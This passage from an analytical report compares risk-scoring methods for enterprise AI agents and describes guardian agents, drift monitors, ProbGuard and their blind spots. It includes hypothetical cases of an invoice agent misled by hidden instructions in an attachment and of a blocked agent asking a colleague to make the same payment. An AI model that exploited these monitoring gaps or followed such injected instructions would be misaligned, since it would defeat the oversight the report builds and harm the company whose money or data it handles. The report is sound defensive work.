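This is mostly deliberate. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They acknowledge the objection that this could hold back useful tools, and mention voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. A more practical objection is that too many agents may land in the top tier. Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent and put four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next line reached Tier 2.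 A company could use the average to rank agents within a tier, which would at least place Liu and colleagues' autonomous agent (2.33) above their decision-support tool (1.42).

One of their examples also seems to be scored wrongly. They describe transaction agents as systems that carry out purchases and payments, but give their typical transaction agent a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Their rubric gives a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, which would move the example from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

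Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a numerical score for agents in financial institutions. It has three inputs:

- Impact (I), from 1 to 10, is the greatest financial or operational harm that a wrong output could cause. A lookup tool with no power to act scores 1, an agent that advises a human decision-maker 5, and one that can trade without human confirmation 10.
- Autonomy (A), from 1 to 5, runs from human approval of every action to no human review of individual actions.
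- Tool complexity (T) adds up weights for the agent's tools: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for making reversible changes and 5 for making irreversible ones. The total stops at 20.

The risk score is R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T, with a maximum of 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the highest risk here, the reverse of ARC.

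For the invoice agent with human approval, an impact score of 6 is reasonable, and autonomy is 1. Its two reading tools count 0.5 each, and queuing a payment counts 2.5 because someone can still cancel it, so T is 3.5. The score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3.5, or 5.0. That puts the agent in Tier 3, which is the lowest-risk tier here but the highest-risk tier in ARC.

Now suppose the company lets the agent pay routine invoices alone and refer only exceptions to a person. Autonomy rises to 4 and impact to perhaps 8. The payment tool becomes irreversible, so T rises to 6. The score is now 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 6, or 21.6.

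| Version of the invoice agent | TrustX ARC | Recursive Governance |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each payment | Tier 3, highest risk | 5.0, lowest risk |
| The same, without the finance drive | Tier 2, medium risk | 5.0, lowest risk |
| Pays routine invoices alone | Tier 3, highest risk | 21.6, medium risk |

The two methods respond to different changes. ARC takes account of the payroll access, but the agent is already in its top tier, so removing human approval doesn't change the tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score rises fourfold when human approval is removed, but it has no separate input for sensitive data. An assessor could raise the impact score to reflect the payroll access, but the tool score would still leave it out, because the account can open the drive but the drive isn't one of the agent's declared tools.

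The multiplication also gives human approval great weight. An agent with an autonomy score of 1 always falls in the lowest tier, because its risk score can't exceed 14.0 even with the maximum impact and tool scores. That is reasonable if the people approving its actions read each one carefully, but the score will be far too low if tired or hurried staff approve payments without looking.

Narayanan and Nagaraj capped and weighted the tool score so that no agent can leave the lowest tier merely by having many tools. Their simulated inventory of 17 agents includes a document indexer with 60 tools, all read-only. It would have ranked near the top if they had simply added up the tool weights, but with the cap and the weighting it scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. The cap assumes that reading is fairly harmless. However, an indexer that can read every document in a bank could leak a great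 deal, and ARC would put it in its highest tier if any of those documents were regulated data.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, calculate a score directly from a structured record of the agent. The record resembles the bill of materials that software companies use to list a program's components, but it lists what the agent is allowed to do. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has six inputs:

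- the agent's autonomy level
- the risk tier of its most dangerous tool
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to outside systems
- how long it keeps information in memory
- weaknesses in its governance, such as dangerous tools without an approval step, missing logs, no emergency stop or overly broad credentials.

Because of the last input, AgentRiskBOM's score is closer than ARC's to the risk that remains after controls. Missing logs raise the score, and a company can lower it by adding logs. ARC rates the agent before prescribing controls, so better logging wouldn't change the agent's tier. AgentRiskBOM's score is therefore more useful for deciding what to repair than for estimating how much damage would follow if the controls failed.

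Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents. The average was 53.5, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose autonomous agent, had the highest score at 71.0. Only one agent reached the High band and none reached Critical. But seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with dangerous tools, which Dutta and Moharir treat as a reason to review an agent first. A company that filtered its catalogue by band would therefore find one urgent agent instead of the seven it would find by filtering on those two inputs. The paper gives neither the weights nor the formula, so a reader can't use it to score the invoice agent or work out why all but one of the agents scored below the High band.

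Because the record is structured, software can also compare two versions of it. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logs, and their program identified all of them. This result is unsurprising for a comparison of labelled fields, but the comparison addresses a real weakness of catalogues. If version 14 of the invoice agent has a new payment tool, the program can flag the change before the agent goes live, although it can't detect a change that nobody entered in the record.

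### Scoring a single action

An agent may do both trivial and dangerous things in the same hour, so *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action in its context instead of giving the agent one fixed score. The system can run before deployment, with people reviewing the agent's planned actions, or while the agent works.

A language model first identifies the relevant kinds of risk, which AURA calls dimensions, and the circumstances that bear on them, called contexts. It gives each pairing of a dimension and a context a score from 0 to 1. Each dimension has a weight, and the contexts within a dimension have shares that add up to 1. The result is the gamma score:

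gamma = sum over dimensions of [weight × sum over contexts of (share × score)]

Dividing gamma by the total weight and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and refers those above 60 to a human.

Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. Financial loss has a weight of 0.75 and two equally important contexts, the new bank details (0.9) and the size of the payment (0.5), which average 0.7. Privacy has a weight of 0.25 and a single context, scored 0.1. The gamma score is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.55, which becomes 55 on the final scale. This is just below the threshold for human review, even though new bank details are a classic sign of invoice fraud.

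This is the averaging problem that ARC avoids. AURA partly addresses it by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. For this payment, the concentration figure is about 62 out of 100, a sign that one or two pairings account for much of the risk. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend looking at such outliers separately. A company that based its rules on the gamma score alone would lose this protection.

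The choice of dimensions could make the problem worse. Satta Chiris and Mishra drew their core dimensions from 11 governance frameworks, whose most common themes are accountability, transparency and fairness. They suggest giving these general themes 50% of the weight, industry-specific risks 40%, and action-specific risks 10%. If a company counted the changed bank details as an action-specific risk, the change could add at most 10 points to the score. General principles such as transparency are important when a company designs an agent, but they are little help in judging whether this payment is fraudulent.

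AURA also relies on a language model for most of its inputs. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that models can give different answers to equivalent descriptions. AURA reuses earlier scores and refers uncertain cases to people, which should reduce the variation. Any of these methods could do its arithmetic correctly and still give inconsistent scores or fail to predict which agents cause harm.

### Signs that an agent is misbehaving now

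Ratings of current behaviour usually start from a record of what is normal. Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage sign-ins, builds a baseline of each agent's usual activity, raises the agent's risk level when something suspicious happens, and lists risky agents in a report. According to Microsoft's documentation, suspicious events include opening an unfamiliar resource, signing in much more often than usual, trying to reach something without permission, and acting on behalf of a user whose own account looks compromised.

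The risk level can trigger access rules. A company can, for example, block every agent that Entra rates as high risk. Unlike a catalogue entry, the score can then stop an agent without anyone reading a report, which also makes false alarms more disruptive. An invoice agent may sign in unusually often at the end of the quarter simply because it has more invoices to process.

In April 2026 Microsoft's documentation listed all of these detections as offline, meaning Entra assessed the activity after it happened. If the invoice agent opened the payroll for the first time, an access rule could block its later requests but not that one. This could still prevent most of the harm from an agent that leaks data gradually, but it would be too late to stop a single large payment. Microsoft may have added faster detections since then, so companies that rely on these rules should check how quickly the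 risk level changes.

A baseline works best when the agent signs in with its own account rather than an employee's. New agents have little history to compare with, and if an agent was misconfigured from the start, its baseline may include the misbehaviour.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose looking at an agent's reasoning as well as its activity. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. During testing, the company collects samples of this text (at least 500 for the riskiest agents) and has people check at least a tenth of them. Software converts each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists. This average, called the Golden Path, is the agent's baseline.

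Once the agent is in use, the software compares the baseline with an average of the agent's recent reasoning. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and rises as they diverge. If the score is just above the threshold, the software sends some of the agent's recent reasoning to a human reviewer. If the score is more than 1.5 times the threshold, or stays above the threshold for too long, the software takes the agent out of service.

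The threshold has to allow for chance, because even a well-behaved agent's recent average comes from a limited number of runs and will shift a little. Narayanan and Nagaraj repeatedly draw two random sets of samples from the approved reasoning, one the size of the baseline and one the size of the recent window, and record the distance between their averages. They then set the threshold so that ordinary variation exceeds it only as often as the company will tolerate, such as 5% of the time. A common shortcut splits the baseline into two equal halves instead. In their simulation, the shortcut flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents when nothing was wrong with them. With the matched sample sizes, the monitor cleared all the normal agents and flagged all those with simulated drift.

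That result shows that the calibration matters, but the drift was simulated, and real misbehaviour may be much harder to separate from normal variation. Narayanan and Nagaraj also concede that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Averaging is another weakness, because if the recent window covers 100 runs and the invoice agent is tricked once, the other 99 runs will largely hide the bad one. The method seems better suited to detecting a lasting change in an agent than a single fraudulent payment.

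An agent may also become unreliable because of another agent. If an agent that extracts bank details from invoices starts making mistakes, the agent that queues the payments can behave as usual and still pay the wrong account. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore record which agents depend on which others. When an agent fails its tests, their system blocks every agent downstream of it. In their simulation, when a trade-execution agent failed, the system blocked six others and left the remaining ten running.

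This status is separate from the design score. In the simulation, a reporting agent with a design score of only 4.8 was blocked because it depended on the failed agent through two others. A credit-decision agent with a score of 33.8 kept running because nothing upstream of it had failed. A rule that blocked agents by design score alone would have shut down the credit agent and let the reporting agent work with bad data.

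## Whether risk scores are consistent and predict harm

Risk scores direct attention to the right agents only if assessors agree on them and high-scoring agents go on to cause more harm. Assessors could agree on scores that don't predict harm, for example by giving every agent a 5, which would tell the company nothing about which agents are riskier. Disagreement makes it harder for scores to predict harm, because when two assessors put the same agent in different bands, at least one of them is wrong.

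### What the makers of agent scores have tested

The evidence for four of the methods described above is thin.

| Method | What its makers scored | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | Ten invented attack scenarios | AIVSS scores with CVSS scores |
| TrustX ARC | Seven hypothetical agent profiles | Tiers for different types of agent |
| Recursive Governance | A simulated inventory of 17 agents | The formula with a simple sum |
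| AgentRiskBOM | Records of 13 real open-source agents | Two scoring formulas |

None of these exercises measured agreement between independent assessors, and none used records of harm that agents had caused.

Dutta and Moharir came closest to testing consistency when they scored the same 13 records with a second formula that used different weights. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. But the formulas gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The order of the agents therefore seems more consistent than their labels, which is a problem for a company that assigns controls by label. Human assessors would probably agree less than the formulas did, because both formulas used the same records, while people can also disagree about what a record should contain. Dutta and Moharir recommend calibrating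 the labels with human security reviewers.

A one-point difference in how assessors rate each input can move an agent into another tier. With an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 4, the version of the invoice agent that pays routine invoices on its own scored 21.6 under Recursive Governance, in the middle tier. An assessor who rated both inputs one point higher would get 29.4, in the top tier, and one who rated both a point lower would get 15.0, in the bottom tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the business owner to set the impact score and the chief risk officer to countersign it. That may catch careless scoring, but the officer sees the owner's score before approving it, so the two assessments aren't independent.

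ARC has a different weakness. It puts an agent in the top tier if the agent scores a 3 on any of twelve dimensions. This keeps a serious risk from being averaged away, but it also means that one mistaken 3 can put an agent in the top tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and each assessor has a 3% chance of wrongly giving one on each dimension. If the errors are independent, an assessor will put the agent in the top tier about 31% of the time, and two assessors will disagree about its tier about 42% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and have tried to limit this with detailed definitions.

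Detailed definitions help only if assessors apply them in the same way, and OWASP doesn't always follow its own. In one of its scenarios, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the assistant full marks for self-modification because its goal changes. But under the rubric, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get full marks. Those that can change only their own prompt or settings get half marks. With half marks, the score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7, and the flaw would be rated Medium instead of High.

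It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. In a scenario about missing logs, OWASP scores natural language and context as zero, reasoning that neither contributes to the fault. But the rubric is based on what the agent can do. If the agent takes plain-language instructions and acts on broad signals from its surroundings, an assessor could reasonably give full marks for both, which would raise the score from 8.3 (High) to 9.2 (Critical).

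### What CVSS shows about agreement

Security teams have used CVSS for years, so there is much better evidence on how consistently people apply it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had been scoring software flaws with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant used CVSS 3.1 to score four flaws from written descriptions.

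About 70% of participants classed a flaw in the Chrome browser as an attack over the network and 30% as a local attack. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% chose local and 40% network. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers vary as much as random ones. It was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat, both of which they class as poor. The Acrobat result wasn't clearly better than chance.

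The official guidance contributes to the inconsistency. One CVSS document classes the Acrobat flaw as "local" because the fault lies in software on the victim's computer, but it also recommends "network" if the victim could load the file either locally or over a network. An invoice attachment with hidden instructions is similarly hard to class, since it arrives by email but does its damage when the agent reads it.

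Wunder and colleagues also asked people to score the same flaws again nine months later. Of the 59 who did, 68% changed a severity rating. Each person scored several flaws, so the 68% may include people who changed only one rating. A company that rescored its catalogue every year could still see agents move between risk bands even though the agents themselves had not changed.

These results may overstate how much assessors usually disagree, because the study deliberately used flaws and criteria that experts had described as troublesome. But it left out the criteria that depend most on context, such as how much damage an attack would do. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge damage, compared with eight times for the choice between network and local. Scores for agents rely heavily on judgements about damage, so I expect them to have the same problem, though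 a company assessing its own agents should have more context than the survey participants had.

Earlier studies also found inconsistent scoring. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi with 384 participants, in which 38% of ratings differed in severity band from the US National Vulnerability Database. In a 2020 study by Allodi and colleagues, computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but scores from those two groups also varied widely.

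Clearer criteria would probably reduce errors more than using more experienced assessors would. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the CVSS criteria than with assessors' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of participants had never read. The separate damage ratings in CVSS 4.0 already replace one troublesome criterion, whether an attack spreads beyond the flawed component.

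Any remaining disagreement carries over into AIVSS scores, but the formula makes it look smaller. For the more autonomous invoice agent, a two-point difference in CVSS changes the unmitigated AIVSS score by only 0.7, because the formula scores every flaw in that agent between 6.3 and 10. Even a trivial bug would score 6.3. Assessors could therefore agree closely on the scores without learning much about which flaws matter.

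### Whether a high score means more harm

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, states that it measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Severity is how bad an attack would be, while risk also depends on how likely the attack is, so a CVSS score was never meant to predict harm by itself. Spring and colleagues argued in 2018 that companies often ignore this distinction and that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification, according to a summary by Wunder and colleagues.

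The scores for agents mostly share this gap. ARC has no input for how often an agent makes mistakes or is attacked. AIVSS scores depend partly on whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, but active attacks get almost the same multiplier as a working exploit. An agent that handles ten payments a year and one that handles ten thousand could get identical scores under either method, although the second has far more chances to go wrong.

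Adding a rough estimate of likelihood doesn't necessarily fix this. Many companies rate risks on a grid, with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Suppose a company rates a yearly likelihood above 10% and damage above 100,000 euros as high. One agent has a 9% chance of causing a million-euro loss, and another has an 11% chance of causing a 110,000-euro loss. The grid puts the second agent in the top cell and the first in a lower one, even though the first agent's expected loss is 90,000 euros a year, more than seven times the second's 12,100.

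Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices do worst when the most damaging events are also the rarest. This pattern may be common among AI agents, because companies tend to require human approval for the agents that could do the most damage. If the approval works, those agents will have the fewest incidents.

Cox's argument applies most directly to Recursive Governance, which multiplies impact by autonomy. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 gets the same product as one with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 2, but nobody has shown that they are equally dangerous. ARC avoids this problem because it takes the highest rating instead of multiplying, but its broad bands still treat very different agents alike.

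### From several flaws to one score per agent

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores, so a catalogue needs another way to combine the scores of an agent with several flaws. Suppose one agent has flaws that score 9.2, 4.1 and 4.0, and another has a single flaw that scores 6.5. Averaging would rank the first agent as less risky, at 5.8 against 6.5, even though it has the only Critical flaw. Finding another minor flaw in the first agent would lower its average further.

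Adding the scores up would create the opposite problem, because a dozen trivial flaws would outweigh one Critical flaw. A catalogue could instead rank agents by the band of their worst flaw, and break ties by the number of flaws in that band. This method uses only the order of the bands. Similarly, ARC gives a system made of several agents the tier of its riskiest member. Either way, an untested agent will have no known flaws and look safe, so the catalogue should also record the date of each agent's last test.

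OWASP treats scores within a band as equivalent, so the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 doesn't matter, but the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 does because it crosses a boundary. This is reasonable for ordinal scores if the boundaries are sound and assessors can place flaws on the correct side of them, but the half-mark for self-modification shows how easily a flaw can move across a boundary.

The mitigation factor affects scores even more. Strong mitigation multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67, which limits it to 6.7 out of 10 and keeps it below the High band, whatever the agent controls. In one of OWASP's scenarios, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. That flaw scores 9.2 without mitigation and 6.1 with strong mitigation, which is lower than the 7.1 for the online assistant that gives inaccurate answers.

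OWASP meant 0.67 as a limit on how far mitigation can reduce a score, since no defence removes all the risk. OWASP calls the number provisional, but raising it by 0.03, to 0.70, would let the very worst flaws stay High after the full reduction, which none can do now. A company that uses AIVSS to decide which agents get a guardian should probably look at the unmitigated score too, especially if the team that built the defences also rated them.

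### Is a rough score better than none?

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of CVSS users considered it inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Their position is sensible because a security team with 300 agents has to decide where to start, and without a score it may start with the agent that drew the most recent complaint. A published rubric also lets people dispute specific factors, such as the payroll access that put the invoice agent in ARC's top tier. Dutta and Moharir similarly defend their score as a way to sort agents and notice changes, and don't claim that it can certify an agent as safe.

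I find this convincing when the score is used only to decide which agents a person reviews first. It is much less convincing when a low score means that nobody watches the agent. A complicated score should also have to outperform a simple rule, such as "review every agent that can move money or change live systems without approval first". A company could apply that rule from a good catalogue record in a few minutes, and assessors would probably disagree about it less often than about the score.

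### A study that would settle it

Companies could test whether risk scores are consistent and whether they predict harm, mostly with information they already have. To test consistency, two assessors would score every agent from the same record without seeing each other's answers. The study should correct their agreement for chance, because two assessors who each label 90% of agents low-risk and 10% high-risk at random will still agree 82% of the time.

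The company would then keep the scores unchanged for a year and count the incidents in each band. It should record the cost of each incident and how many actions each agent took, since a busy agent has more opportunities to cause harm. The people who decide what counts as an incident shouldn't know the agents' scores. The study should test whether the score predicts harm better than the simple rule.

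One company may not have enough agents to test whether risk scores predict harm. Suppose the lowest and highest risk bands each hold 100 agents, and two agents in the lowest band and six in the highest have an incident. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. With 1,000 agents in each band and the same incident rates, the counts would be 20 and 60, a gap that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Most companies would have to pool their results with others.

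The hardest problem is that the scores affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. Agents with high scores get closer supervision, which prevents some incidents and so would make a good score look useless. Closer supervision also makes the remaining incidents easier to notice, which would make a useless score look good. To reduce this difference in detection, reviewers could read a random sample of traces from every score band with equal care. To account for the prevented incidents, the company could randomly give some agents in each band closer supervision than others, while keeping basic safeguards on all of them. It would then also learn how much harm the extra supervision prevents.

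## How a guardian agent works

A company can use risk scores to decide which agents need close supervision. A guardian agent then judges each action those agents take, often before it takes effect.

### One payment, from request to verdict

Suppose the version of the invoice agent that pays routine invoices on its own receives a 4,200-euro invoice from a regular supplier, with a new bank account for the payment. The agent's language model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies the payment tool, the supplier, the amount and the account number. The model can only produce text, so no money moves until other software, often called the harness, reads the call and runs the tool. A guardian placed between the model and the tool can therefore still prevent the payment.

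An ordinary content filter would probably pass the payment request, because it contains nothing offensive or secret. *The Guardians*, by the practitioner slavadubrov (2026), distinguishes content filters, which check the text of a single model response, from guardians, which check what an agent tries to do across the whole sequence of tool use.

The tool call alone doesn't give a guardian much to go on either, since the supplier is real and the amount is ordinary. A well-designed guardian would also receive:

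- the agent's catalogue record, with its purpose, permissions and risk score
- the task that the agent is supposed to be doing
- the trace, which shows that the account number came from an email attachment
- facts from other systems, such as the bank details in the supplier's file.

In this division of labour, "sentinels" gather the context and "operatives" use it to act, according to the notes in *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*.

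The guardian compares the proposed action with the agent's permissions, its task and its usual behaviour. These comparisons can give different answers. The invoice agent is allowed to pay suppliers, paying this one is part of its job, and it copied the account number correctly. But nobody authorised it to accept new bank details from an attachment. The guardian then has four options:

- Allow: the harness runs the tool call unchanged.
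- Block: the harness rejects the call, usually with a reason that the agent can read.
- Amend: the guardian changes the call or reduces the agent's permissions before it continues.
- Escalate: the guardian holds the call until a person decides.

Escalation is best for this payment, because an employee can phone the supplier on the number already on file. If a coding agent proposed deleting a table from the live customer database, the guardian might block the call or amend it to run on a test copy. The guardian would also have to check what an agent tried next, because an invoice agent that can't use the payment tool might email a colleague and ask for the same payment.

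Escalation is worthwhile only if it is fairly rare. In a post on agents that operate computer systems, Microsoft accepts that people should review irreversible actions with serious consequences, but points out that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still running the system one click at a time.

### Rules, statistics and model judges

According to the notes on Gartner's guide, the company recommends that guardians run the cheapest checks first, starting with fixed rules, then statistical models of behaviour, and then model judges.

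A computer can apply a fixed rule almost instantly, and the rule can depend on what the agent has already done. *Securing Agents Without Defeating Their Purpose*, by the access-control vendor Oso, gives the example of a lawyer's agent that reads a client's email. After that, the agent can email only the people in that conversation, so it can reply to the client but can't pass the information to opposing counsel. A similar rule could stop the invoice agent from sending anything outside the company once it has opened a payroll file.

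Fixed rules cover only the problems that someone anticipated. A ban on payments above 5,000 euros would let the 4,200-euro payment through. A rule that holds any payment to a recently changed account would catch it, but someone has to write that rule before the fraud happens.

Statistical checks can catch problems that nobody anticipated, because they don't need a description of each bad action. Some compare an agent with its own past behaviour, as Microsoft Entra does when it raises an agent's risk level. Others estimate what the agent is likely to do next. These checks can raise false alarms, since unusual actions are often harmless, and may miss harmful actions that look routine.

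A model judge can apply a policy written in plain language to the proposed action and its trace. It could detect that the sender of the invoice's covering email presses for payment today and asks the agent not to contact the supplier's usual representative. Writing a fixed rule for every version of that email would be hard.

The judge's main drawback is cost. If it read 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of the 60,000 daily actions in the earlier example, it would process 600 million tokens a day, or 30 million if cheaper checks settled 95% of the actions. Gartner's guide also advises going straight to a judge when the context is ambiguous, the stakes are high, the agent has caused concern before, or simple filters clearly can't decide.

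The savings from running simple checks first depend on which actions those checks can approve on their own. If the rules approve every payment below the limit without further checks, the suspicious email never reaches the judge. It is safer to let rules approve only actions that are harmless in any context, such as looking up a purchase order, and to send other permitted actions on to the next check.

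### How ProbGuard predicts unsafe behaviour

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical guardian that tries to intervene before an agent proposes anything unsafe. ProbGuard reduces the agent's situation to a small number of states, each defined by yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. An expert chooses the facts and marks the unsafe states, such as a stove left on unattended for too long.

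ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In Wang and colleagues' example, the records contain 184 steps that begin with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The robot turns the stove on in 31 of them, so the chain gives that step a probability of about 17%.

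Some steps are possible but never occur in the records. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard normally adds 1 to the count of every step that the expert considers possible:

probability of a step = (times observed + 1) ÷ (steps from this state + number of possible next states)

If an agent reached a state 20 times and always took the first of two possible next steps, the second would get a probability of 1 ÷ 22, or about 5%.

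While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the invoice agent's records produce this chain:

- 90% of invoices have the bank details on file, and the agent pays them safely.
- 10% have new bank details. The agent checks these with the supplier 70% of the time and pays without checking 30% of the time, which is unsafe.

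When the agent opens an invoice, its probability of staying safe is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.97. If the invoice turns out to have new bank details, the probability falls to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene when the new details appeared, before the agent proposed a payment. With a threshold of 0.6 it would never intervene, and with 0.98 it would intervene on every invoice.

The guardian also needs a limit on how far ahead it predicts. An agent with a 97% chance of handling each invoice safely has only about a 5% chance of handling 100 in a row safely, so a guardian that predicted that far ahead would intervene all the time.

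ProbGuard mainly intervenes by stopping the task or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning describes the rule at risk, the current state and the reason for the prediction. After a warning, the agent still decides what to do.

Wang and colleagues tested both on simulated household tasks, using an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
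|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the task | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the task | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the task | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the task | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe behaviour, but few companies would accept it because the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as it did without a guardian. Warnings led to less unsafe behaviour and more completed tasks than stopping the task at a threshold of 0.5. However, warnings only help if the agent responds to them, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may not.

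Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the collision or traffic violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios. In three of them, the warning came less than a second ahead, which is probably too late to be much use.

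With a threshold of 0.7, six of the seven warnings came at least 13 seconds ahead, and the earliest came 38.66 seconds ahead. But at that threshold every safe drive also triggered a false alarm, so a warning gave no indication that a drive was unsafe. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was still 75%. The 38.66-second figure in Wang and colleagues' summary therefore shouldn't count as evidence that ProbGuard can give useful warnings that early.

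ProbGuard adds little delay. In the household tests, each calculation took about 430 milliseconds. Looking up answers calculated in advance for every state cut this to 5–8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and less than 50 for a chain with 32 states. In the driving tests, monitoring took about 100 milliseconds. Larger chains are harder to handle because each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Five facts allow up to 32, and 20 allow more than a million.

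ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models would need 185 to 1,016 runs for 95% confidence that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the true one. Even a ten-point error could lower the invoice agent's estimate from 0.97 to 0.87, and at a threshold of 0.9 ProbGuard would then intervene on every invoice.

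More data wouldn't help if the expert left out an important fact. If no state records whether the bank details are new, a safe invoice and a fraudulent one look identical. The chain also doesn't record how the agent reached its current state, so an agent that read a malicious instruction six steps ago may be in the same state as one that didn't. ProbGuard learns the chain before deployment and doesn't update it, so a chain from version 14 of the invoice agent could be wrong for version 15.

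Wang and colleagues contrast ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system that relies on hand-written rules and usually reacts only when a violation is imminent. They argue that ProbGuard needs less manual work. It doesn't need a rule for every path to an unsafe state, but an expert still has to define the facts, the possible steps and the unsafe states. That took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for the car.

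### Where the guardian sits

| Placement | What it can examine | What it misses | Whether it can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent platform | The agent's instructions, trace and tool calls | Agents on other platforms | Yes, before the tool runs |
| At a gateway for tool calls | Calls from any agent that goes through the gateway | Calls that bypass it, and often the reasoning behind a call | Yes, for calls that reach it |
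| Reading logs afterwards | Whatever different systems record | Anything they don't record | Only if the harm is gradual or reversible |

A guardian inside the agent platform has the most context and can examine both the invoice and the payment request before the money moves. But it usually covers only that platform, as Orchid Security points out in The Hacker News. If the invoice agent hands the payment to an agent on another company's cloud service, the first platform's guardian may never examine the final call.

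A gateway can cover agents from several platforms, provided their tool calls go through it. For example, *Your AI agents are now employees* (Cornelissen, 2026) describes how Microsoft added Defender's protections to the gateway that Agent 365 uses for tools. That feature was in preview in May. Orchid warns that gateways can slow work down and create a false sense of security, because a team that connects an agent directly to the payment system avoids the check. A gateway may also receive a payment request without the email that prompted it, in which case even a good judge would have little information for assessing the request.

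Log readers are the easiest to add because they don't interrupt the agent. Orchid considers products of this type better at observing than at intervening. The consultancy Cognizant similarly says in *Systems of trust* (2026) that a record of an unauthorised transfer helps a company investigate it but doesn't prevent it.

The design of a company's processes partly determines whether a log reader is too late. If the bank sends payments in one batch at 5 p.m., an alert at noon leaves five hours to cancel the fraudulent one. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, someone can restore them. Making actions reversible could be cheaper than making the guardian faster, but it doesn't help with leaked data.

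Companies can also combine placements. Gartner's guide describes hybrid designs that run some checks on the device where the agent works and the rest in the cloud. These designs suit coding agents on staff laptops, whose actions may never reach a gateway, but they are harder to build. The guide also notes that agent platforms still lack standard interfaces for connecting guardians.

### Microsoft's guardian agents

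Microsoft announced its own Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026. They are part of Project Perception, a security system of several AI agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* describes red agents that look for weaknesses, blue agents that investigate threats and green agents that apply fixes. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, blue and green agents supervise the company's other agents.

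The process starts with a risk assessment that Microsoft calls Dynamic Agent Risk. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) reports that the assessment combines signals from accounts, data, devices, networks and the agent's own activity, and updates continuously while the agent works. It factors in what the agent can reach, how much damage the agent could do and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or the company intended.

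Access rules become stricter as the risk rises. They can make an agent's access read-only, reduce the data it can reach, restrict its network connections or require human approval. At the highest risk levels, they can isolate or stop the agent. In Microsoft's example, an expense-processing agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its task. The system then stops it from approving expenses but still lets it review them.

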